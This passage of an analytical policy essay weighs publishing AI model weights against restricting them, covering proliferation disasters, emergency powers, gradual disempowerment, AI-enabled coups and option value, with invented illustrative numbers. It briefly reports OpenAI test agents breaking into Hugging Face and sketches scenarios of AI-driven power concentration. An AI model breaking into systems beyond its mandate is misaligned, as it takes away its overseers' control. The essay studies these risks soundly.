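The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the first path in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, physics works differently, so anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current.

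Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and no world authority can reliably stop states. Among billions of people, there are also a few who would kill on a huge scale even if they died themselves.

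A calculation with invented numbers shows why ordinary policing wouldn't be enough. Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. If 10,000 specialists have the ability, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. If a published model gives the ability to 100 million people, there would be an average of ten catastrophes a year. If police prevented 90 per cent of them, the yearly chance of at least one would still be 63 per cent. To bring that chance back down to 0.1 per cent, police would have to prevent 99.99 per cent.

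Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of forbidden work, and officers step in when it finds them. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it that way.

Publishing weights pushes governments toward concentrating control. A government can have a dangerous closed model switched off, but it can't recall one whose weights have been published, so it has to watch the people who might use it.

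No open model so far is close to being a black ball. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, but software owners can fix the flaws it exploits. A model that reliably guided amateurs through making a pandemic virus would come much closer. After an attack with such a model, emergency control might be a reasonable response, and many people who now oppose mass surveillance might vote for it.

Governments also keep crisis powers that they no longer need. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew by a ratchet effect. It took on new powers in both world wars and the Depression, then gave up some of them, but never returned to where it would have been without the crisis. Federal spending alone doesn't show this well, because it rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944 and was back to about 11 per cent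 by 1948. Higgs was more concerned with legal authority and with what people get used to. When Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933, for example, he relied on a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies. A crisis isn't enough by itself to expand government, however. In the depression of the 1890s the government refused most demands to intervene, and Higgs attributes the difference largely to what people then believed government was for.

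The surveillance powers that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001 are a useful test, because Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, which covered access to business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used the business records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and both provisions lapsed in March 2020 after the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree on another renewal.

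Two of the 16 provisions therefore ended in a little over 18 years, a recovery rate of about 0.7 per cent a year. This is slower than the rate at which established dictatorships have become democracies. But the figure comes from a single law, and some of the permanent provisions were minor. More importantly, these powers lasted without making the American government impossible to remove. The presidency changed parties in 2009, 2017 and 2021, and journalists, judges and legislators were able to end the worst abuse.

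*Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 per cent of democracies began to decline in an ordinary year (an invented baseline), 7 per cent would do so in an emergency. Some of that difference may come from leaders who declare an emergency because they already want to escape constraints on their power. But none of those emergencies was an engineered pandemic, and a larger shock could have a larger effect.

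A disaster could end open release without ending democracy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that "one misuse could end openness altogether", because the dangers may become clear only after an incident that turns the public against open models in general. On 28 July, Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was already weighing a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident. The administration was also finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Much of the industry opposed a ban, but its opposition would probably count for much less in the week after a disaster.

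### From restriction to spread

A closed model's capabilities can still spread through theft, leaks, distillation or rivals' releases. An analyst should count this spread as a drawback of restriction only if restriction causes it, because spread that restriction merely fails to prevent would have happened anyway.

Theft is partly a consequence of restriction, because nobody needs to steal public weights and a model becomes more valuable to spies when its owner confines it to a few users. Distillation is mostly not a consequence of restriction, because a competitor can distil only a model it can query. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2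 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved either claim. If both are true, the capabilities spread because American companies were selling access, and tighter restrictions would have made copying harder.

Restriction can also make the same amount of spread more harmful by taking tools away from defenders. Three days after Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 100 cybersecurity leaders complained in an open letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", The Next Web reports. One security researcher told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he uses frontier models to see how skills such as persuasion and finding software flaws are developing. He worries that without them defenders would have fewer ways to anticipate what comes next.

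### Did the June order cause a release?

The events of June 2026 look like a clear case of a restriction causing a rival to release its model weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the order that led to the Mythos shutdown, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Within days Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" (Shen, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, 2026). In a statement that the forum user easygenes reposted, Tang promised to meet "external blockades" with "radical openness".

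Reports disagree about when GLM-5.2 was released because Z.ai released it in steps. The article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* dates the release to one day after the order. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, treated the model as open by 15 June. On 13 June, however, Z.ai had opened GLM-5.2 only to subscribers of its coding service. It promised that day to release the weights the following week, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), and Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* confirmed that they weren't yet on Hugging Face.

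The weights came out on 16 June, four days after the order. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) and NVIDIA both give that date, and SemiAnalysis found that the model's Hugging Face page dates from the same day. A Chinese report, 智东西's *一手实测智谱最强模型！AI编程“御三家”要成型了？* (2026), gives 17 June, possibly because of the time difference.

Z.ai had almost certainly finished GLM-5.2 before the order. No company can train a model of 753 billion parameters in a day, and the order came three days after Fable 5's launch. Z.ai had also begun testing GLM-5.2 with some subscribers a couple of days before the general opening, according to 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026). Outsiders would therefore have had access to the model before Anthropic heard from the government.

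The company had probably planned to publish the weights as well. According to Build Fast with AI, Z.ai offered the previous version, GLM-5.1, through its servers on 27 March and released the weights on 7 April. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reported the release of those weights on 8 April. Z.ai also offered GLM-5.2 through its servers first, but released the weights three days later instead of 11. If the order hurried the release, it may have done so by about a week, which hardly matters for a model that could stay dangerous for years.

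Z.ai also had a financial reason to move quickly. Caixin's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026) notes that the launch came shortly before the end of a lock-up, a period in which some investors cannot sell their shares in the company. Z.ai's share price had nearly halved in the two weeks before the launch.

The order seems to have influenced how Z.ai presented the launch. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday. Z.ai opened the model to subscribers at 5:21 in the evening, exactly 12 hours later if Albergotti was using Washington time. This may be a coincidence, but it looks like a deliberate reply.

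The order may have a more lasting effect by helping Z.ai raise money. On 15 June, the first trading day after the launch, Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48 per cent, Caixin reports. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, told Shen that the market had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created". Z.ai lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to CnTechPost, so it depends on investors to pay for its next models. It was planning to raise 15 billion yuan by listing in Shanghai, and a higher share price makes that easier. But the order wasn't the only thing that attracted buyers. Chang connects the launch with the rising price of American models, and Z.ai's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans.

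So the June order probably didn't cause the release of GLM-5.2. It may have given Z.ai more customers and cheaper capital, which would speed up later releases more than this one. A researcher could test that by checking whether Z.ai's revenue from abroad jumped in June and stayed high after Fable 5 came back.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and it tried to prolong this monopoly through secrecy. A 1946 law prevented it from sharing weapons information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain decided in January 1947 to make its own and tested one in October 1952. This is a fairly clear case of restriction encouraging spread, although Britain might have wanted an independent bomb anyway.

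The Soviet case is more like GLM-5.2. Secrecy didn't cause the Soviet programme, which Stalin's government had begun during the war, before the United States had a monopoly. Secrecy also failed to protect the design, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet device closely copied. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

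The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to how fast AI would spread. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed years to obtain uranium and build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. A state that steals a model's weights can run them almost at once if it has enough chips. A government that cuts off a model's customers also sends them to a competitor, which couldn't happen with atomic bombs because nobody was selling them.

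The American nuclear monopoly is an even worse guide to whether a government that alone controlled advanced AI would make its power permanent. The United States didn't use its four years as the only nuclear power to make its position permanent, but it had few bombs for most of that time, and bombs can't run a police force or do research. Advanced AI might do both, so four years of exclusive control over it could give a government much more lasting power.

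### Adding up the risks

Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster from proliferation, q the share of such disasters that bring permanent control, and e the yearly chance of entrenchment that comes about directly, without a disaster. When these chances are small,

Yearly chance of entrenchment ≈ e + p × q

The figures below are invented. Restriction prevents three quarters of the disasters but doubles the chance of direct entrenchment.

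| | Release | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster from proliferation (p) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of disasters that bring permanent control (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Entrenchment through a disaster (p × q) | 1% | 0.25% |
| Direct entrenchment (e) | 1% | 2% |
| Total entrenchment | 2% | 2.25% |

When the link between the two mistakes is included, restriction and release carry almost the same risk of entrenchment, and a modest change in one input can reverse which policy is riskier. If the link is ignored, restriction appears to double the risk. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

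| Input | Value in the example | Restriction has the lower total if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disasters that bring permanent control | 50% | above 67% |
| Disasters under release, if restriction still prevents three quarters | 2% | above 2.7% |
| Direct entrenchment under restriction | 2% | below 1.75% |
| Direct entrenchment under release, if restriction still doubles it | 1% | below 0.75% |

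Making restriction better at preventing disasters can't reverse the order by itself. Even if it prevented every one, the totals would only be equal at 2 per cent.

A q of 50 per cent is much higher than the American experience after 2001 suggests. If q is 10 per cent, the total is 1.2 per cent under release and about 2.05 per cent under restriction, so the link then adds little to the case for restriction. For q to reach 50 per cent, the disaster would have to be close to Bostrom's black ball, or the government would need AI that let it keep its emergency powers without most people's cooperation.

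These totals count only entrenchment, but the disasters themselves also do harm. In the original example, restriction prevents 1.5 disasters per hundred years and adds 0.25 cases of entrenchment. It therefore does less harm overall if a disaster, apart from any control it leads to, is more than a sixth as bad as permanent control. With q at 10 per cent, the disaster would have to be more than 57 per cent as bad. So someone who believes disasters usually lead to tyranny has a stronger reason to restrict, even if they fear only tyranny.

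The 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster under restriction depends on how restriction affects spread. Suppose that theft and better-funded foreign rivals raised that chance to 1.5 per cent. The total chance of permanent control would then be 2.75 per cent, and restriction would do less harm overall only if a disaster were more than one and a half times as bad as permanent control. One developer's choice changes all these chances much less than a national policy would, but the same ratios apply if it changes them in the same proportions.

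### When an incident or a restriction helps

The two links can also work in the opposite direction. In November 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers and disrupted an estimated 6,000 of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The US government prosecuted him under an existing law and paid for an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which helped computer owners coordinate repairs, but it didn't require programmers to have licences.

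An incident can even strengthen the case for openness. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of their actions, according to The Next Web. Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 members and cited the investigation as a reason for the alliance. But the agents belonged to a company best known for closed models, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would react if an open model did the damage.

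Özcan and colleagues want governments to agree on proportionate rules before a major incident. They propose tiers with stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that developers might eventually give the most dangerous weights only to verified users for approved purposes. A small incident could make such rules politically possible. If half of the disasters in the example followed a smaller incident, and rules adopted in response prevented half of those, the chance of a disaster under release would fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and the total chance of entrenchment from 2 to 1.75 per cent. This assumption is more plausible for hacking, where small incidents are common, than for engineered pathogens, where the first serious warning could be a pandemic.

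Restriction can also slow spread without entrenching anybody, if no single government or company controls it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Most countries later accepted a treaty against acquiring them, with compliance checked by international inspectors, and nine countries have them today. The treaty preserved a privilege for the five states that had already tested a bomb, but the inspectors have never given any government control over another. Inspecting AI would be harder, because a copied file is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

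If several independent bodies shared control over a restricted model, direct entrenchment might rise by a quarter instead of doubling, as it does in the example. Total entrenchment under restriction would then be 1.5 per cent, lower than under release, and there would also be fewer disasters. The June order was very different, because one department imposed it by letter. For restrictions like that, it is safer to assume the risk of entrenchment doubles.

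## Sudden release and slow entrenchment: finding the point of no return

After estimating how likely each error is, an analyst still has to find its point of no return, the moment after which nobody can avoid the outcome without an unacceptable sacrifice, even if the outcome hasn't happened yet. For a release, that moment is usually easy to find. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. During that time, a few people at the company could still decide against publishing, and outsiders knew whom to persuade and roughly how long they had.

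The earlier story of the three licensed companies has no such date. The licensing law and the contracts that followed each looked reversible, and even afterwards historians might disagree about which one was the mistake.

### Attention, blame and review

Releasing a model is easier to review than entrenching a government, because a release has a date and nobody submits a plan for entrenchment. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that before testing a model, developers write down which attackers they are worried about, including the attackers' skills, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's plan in advance so that they can't change the question to fit the results. A reviewer could compare the developer's tests with its list and object before the release.

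Harm from a release is also easier to blame on someone. If someone uses GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital, journalists will ask Z.ai why it published the weights. A minister who supported the licensing law has much less to fear, because any harm from the law may come 15 years later, after hundreds of other people have contributed to it. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to restrict release more than the risks justify. Medicines regulators face a similar incentive, since the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the patients who died waiting for a good one.

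People also tend to overestimate dangers that are easy to picture. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans which of two causes of death was more common. Most chose tornadoes over asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. An engineered plague, familiar from disaster films, is easier to picture than a ministry becoming dependent on its software supplier.

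These biases don't always favour restriction. A developer that expects to win customers by publishing has a strong reason to play down the danger. A release also deserves close attention, because a single decision can prevent the harm. But the steps towards entrenchment rarely get the same attention, and a reviewer who considers them one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 successive laws, contracts and mergers each remove 5 per cent of people's remaining ability to replace those in power. Each might look acceptable, yet together they would leave only about 36 per cent of that ability. If opponents had a 90 per cent chance of reversing each step, independently of the others, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of reversing all 20.

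### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how such steps could add up without anyone planning it. People keep governments and markets working for them partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But these institutions also serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that relies on healthy workers for its revenue has a reason to build hospitals even if its leaders don't care about the sick. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it.

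In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. Businesses make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, so even reluctant employers will feel pressure to replace people. Students will have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which will make employers need AI sooner. Wages could rise for some years and then collapse before AI can do every job, as in one simplified model in the paper, so workers' pay might give them no warning.

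Governments would then need their citizens less. They could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, and use obedient machines in place of police officers who might refuse an order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Culture could also lose a safeguard, because AI systems could keep spreading beliefs that ruin the communities holding them. In the past, such beliefs tended to disappear along with those communities.

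Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these institutions tries to correct another, the correction can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that have grown rich through automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes voters and ministers less likely to restrain them.

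In the milder version of this future, people are richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder version would be harder to notice because the usual statistics would look good. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

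### Elections that stop mattering

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about power passing to AI systems. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes similar changes that leave a few people in charge, which is closer to entrenched control. She discussed these changes in December 2025 with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit.

Hadshar imagines a future American election. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems, and the technology companies that run those systems have biased them towards candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by promising larger payments from the state, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Elections still take place and nobody has lost the vote, but a few owners and executives decide the country's foreign policy and where its money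 goes.

Almost everybody would lose influence in this future, including many people who are powerful today. Hadshar thinks they might still fail to stop it because more urgent matters could distract them, such as a possible war, unemployment or a dispute over whether AI systems deserve rights. Some would also be making too much money to object. And she doubts that outsiders could easily tell ordinary corruption from a change that would permanently take away their power.

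80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a fictional timeline. In 2029 a company called Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government fears China and puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's computer systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI, but backs down when the council forecasts that this would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese victory. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council but don't need to.

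In this story, the point of no return probably comes well before 2035. The president still has the legal power to block the merger in 2032, but cannot independently find out whether blocking it would be a disaster. The council made the crucial mistake when it let Apex supply the advice it would later need to judge Apex. Using another supplier would have been fairly cheap in 2029, and few people would have thought the contract worth debating.

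Hadshar also compares revenue from AI with revenue from oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only democracy among them. Its strong institutions, which predate its discovery of oil, may have protected its democracy, but it depends on oil much less than the others do. If AI companies eventually paid nearly all taxes, even a country with Norway's institutions might not stay democratic.

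### Objections to the gradual story

Tom Davidson, Hadshar's co-author, responded to Kulveit and colleagues in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that people would still own companies and shares after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to those owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let competition take away their power, since trustworthy AI could warn them in time. He guesses that if AI does what its designers intend, extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as everybody losing power.

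This objection does little to reassure someone deciding whether to restrict a model. Davidson accepts that the same pressures could leave power with a few owners, executives and officials, which is the outcome that restriction risks.

He also argues that society can deal with gradual problems as they appear. A coup may succeed before anyone can react, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to study it, with better AI to help them. That is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but it holds only if people can still act once they understand the problem. They may understand it best after strikes and votes have stopped being effective.

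Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios assume people will be passive, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once.

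He is probably right that the change won't be smooth. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. Violent resistance could also give a government an excuse for emergency powers. The differences between countries are more reassuring, because people in one country could see that another had kept its courts and elections working.

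People can rely on AI without losing control to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city could use AI in its schools, buses and courts without reaching that state, as long as voters could still replace the council and the council could still replace the supplier. But a government might keep doing what voters want for years after they have lost the ability to remove it, even though the point of no return has already passed.

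### Gradual releases and sudden coups

Releases can also do harm in small steps. Zhang explains that developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to what attackers can already do. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, for instance, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open models did about as well, which made the release look less significant.

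The comparison is reasonable, but every release raises the level against which developers compare the next one. If each of ten successive models made attackers 10 per cent more capable than the one before, attackers would end up about 2.6 times as capable, although no developer had made more than a small difference. Others can also build on each published model. A reviewer could catch this drift by comparing every new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival.

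Entrenchment can happen overnight. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed they had already won. Slow and sudden change can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions might weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. Hadshar has a similar worry that because armies usually adopt technology slowly, they may have little practice in checking AI systems when a crisis makes them buy many at once. If those systems later helped a president stage a coup, the rushed purchase would have been the point of no return.

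### Ten developers and one mistake

A dangerous model can become public because a single developer misjudges it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how the unilateralist's curse arises in a group of people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If they all act on their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough.

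Suppose ten developers have similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 per cent, even though each developer is right nine times out of ten. To bring the group's risk down to 10 per cent, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1 per cent.

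In practice, developers' errors aren't independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be 10 per cent. The true figure is probably between 10 per cent and the figure for independent errors.

Developers can also learn from one another's restraint. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. A careful bidder allows for this. The calculation above assumes that developers don't, a limitation that *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines. If nine capable rivals have kept similar models closed, the tenth has some evidence that its own tests missed a danger. That evidence is weak, though, if the nine kept their models closed to make money by selling access.

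Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give more weight to the group's judgement than to their own. If no one could publish until at least six of the ten developers judged the model safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 1 in 6,800.

Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of the ten had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, they would block it 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also concede, in a passage that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes, that history doesn't clearly support their principle. AI developers that must all agree before anyone publishes could also agree to keep the technology to themselves, and a lone dissenter might then be the main protection against a cartel.

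### Knowing too late

Waiting for clear evidence that a technology is harmful can make it much harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, despite warnings from some doctors. Strong evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children emerged in the 1970s, long after refineries and carmakers around the world had adapted to the fuel. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

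A developer that publishes a model's weights moves from one side of the dilemma to the other in an afternoon. Before publication, it has to rely on tests. According to Zhang, the researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of an open model will learn more after publication, when it can no longer withdraw the model.

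With entrenchment, the dilemma lasts for years, and correcting a mistake takes years as well. The point of no return therefore comes earlier than the date on which control becomes permanent:

Point of no return = date when people lose the means of correction − time that the correction takes

If courts were to lose all practical power over a dominant AI company in 2036, a case against it would have to begin by about 2031, assuming it took as long as the American case against Google's search monopoly, which took about five years to get from complaint to remedies. If the relevant statistics come out two years late, prosecutors would have to recognise the problem from figures for 2029. A developer that plans to release a model's weights can reverse that decision immediately at any time before publishing them, so the point of no return for a release is essentially the moment of publication.

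### Warning signs and false alarms

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have by tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Nobody knows what level of any of these would be dangerous, and they list finding such thresholds as a research task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar proposal for armies. Commanders might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority, but a study that tracked the same measures for years might detect the trend.

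Researchers also have to choose measures that don't treat every use of AI as a loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI, and counts deferring to a model as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with values and actions that aren't really their own. Similarly, a government that takes good advice from an AI system hasn't necessarily lost control.

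The signs below are suggestions. The first three concern release and the other four concern entrenchment.

| Warning sign | Who could watch | Possible cause of a false alarm | Possible cause of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model far outperforms every published one at hacking or biology | AISI, CAISI, independent laboratories | The model remembers the test questions from its training | Testers don't try the extra training that an attacker would use |
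| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws faster and more cheaply | Security firms, emergency response teams | Companies have started to report attacks more fully | Victims can't tell which model the attackers used |
| DNA suppliers receive more suspicious orders | Suppliers, health agencies | Suppliers have begun checking more carefully | Attackers choose a supplier that doesn't check |
| A ministry can't change its AI supplier within a year | Public auditors | The ministry is halfway through a planned change of systems | Auditors rely on the supplier's own estimate |
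| AI companies pay a fast-growing share of taxes | Tax offices, economists | A few companies had an exceptional year | Other industries' profits come to depend on AI too |
| The police and army need far fewer people to carry out an order | Parliamentary committees | The machines only do transport and maintenance | The government keeps the figures secret |
| Courts and parliament have much weaker AI than the president | Judges, legislators, journalists | A purchase is a few months late | Only the developer knows how good its internal models are |

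Most alarms about a rare danger will be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country is close to the point of no return in 2 years out of every 100, and that the signs raise an alarm in 80 per cent of those years and 10 per cent of the others. About six in seven alarms would be false, so an alarm would be a good reason for an audit but not for breaking up a company.

A false alarm about a release would usually look like an ordinary delay. Researchers would wait a few months for a model that turned out to be harmless, and the developer could still publish it. But if one alarm followed another for years, the delays would become a lasting restriction that no parliament had voted for. If testers missed a real danger, many people would download the model and the release would seem successful until somebody used it in an attack.

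Undetected entrenchment could look like good government for much longer, with a growing economy, falling crime and a popular president. Because such statistics can mislead, auditors would learn more by testing whether correction still works. They could, for example, ask a tax office to run for a week without its main AI supplier. If the office refused because it couldn't collect taxes without the supplier, they would have found a dependence that might not appear in five years of annual reports.

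## Applying option value when both errors may be permanent

The usual advice is to keep a model that might be dangerous closed until someone finds out whether it is, since the developer can still publish it later. Economists call the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open its option value, and they learned to calculate it mainly by studying dams, forests and pollution. Their results support the usual advice if release is the only choice that can do permanent harm. If restriction can too, waiting may be better or worse than deciding at once, depending on how much there is left to learn and how quickly each error becomes harder to avoid in the meantime.

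### Why permanent damage favours waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on whether to develop a natural area when its value undeveloped is still uncertain. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits favours development too much, because it ignores that people can dam a valley later but can't restore it after flooding it. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, trace the name for this bias, the irreversibility effect, to these two papers.

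The same reasoning applies to a developer that thinks its model has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. In this invented example, publishing a safe model brings benefits worth 20, and publishing a dangerous one does net harm of 30. The expected value of publishing now is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5, so a calculation that ignores the option to wait favours release. Waiting a year reduces both the benefits and the harm by a tenth, but the developer then knows whether the model is safe. It publishes only a safe model, so the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 18 = 12.6.

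If the developer learned nothing during that year, waiting would be worth 4.5, slightly less than publishing at once. The difference between 12.6 and 4.5 comes entirely from learning something while the developer can still act on it. Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the developer here cares only about the average outcome.

Later economists found exceptions. Arrow and Fisher had considered only full development or none, and assumed that information would arrive whatever people did. Saphores and Carr note that the effect may disappear if some of the information comes only from development, a case that Fisher and Michael Hanemann called dependent learning. This exception matters a lot for AI, because people discover many uses of a model only after many people have it.

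### When the precaution is hard to reverse too

A decision to leave a valley undeveloped can be reversed later, but money spent on pollution controls may be impossible to recover. In the 1990s Charles Kolstad studied permanent pollution and unrecoverable spending together, in a model where a government chooses how much pollution to allow before and after it learns how harmful the pollution is. According to Pindyck's summary, if the pollution is permanent and the government can abandon its controls without loss, faster learning is a reason to allow less pollution at first, as the 1974 papers would suggest. If some of the money spent on controls can't be recovered, faster learning can be a reason to allow either more or less pollution at first.

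Pindyck's own model shows what the answer depends on. A government can pay once to stop all further emissions of a pollutant. The harm that each tonne does moves up and down unpredictably, and the government watches it and decides when to act. If the harm has no upward or downward trend, the government should act once

θ ≥ [γ / (γ − 1)] × k × r × (r + λ)

where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

θ is the harm one unit of the pollutant does each year, and k is the unrecoverable cost of permanently cutting emissions by one unit a year. As before, r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which the pollutant disappears. The volatility, σ, is how much θ typically changes in a year, so 0.2 means changes of about 20 per cent.

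Without uncertainty, the first factor equals 1, and the rest follows from the loss formula. One unit of pollution does total harm of θ / (r + λ), so preventing one unit every year forever is worth that amount divided by r. The government should act when this value exceeds k. With r = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, γ = ½ + √2.25 = 2, so the first factor is also 2 and uncertainty doubles the threshold. The government waits for clearer evidence of harm because the harm might still fall, in which case it would be better off not having paid.

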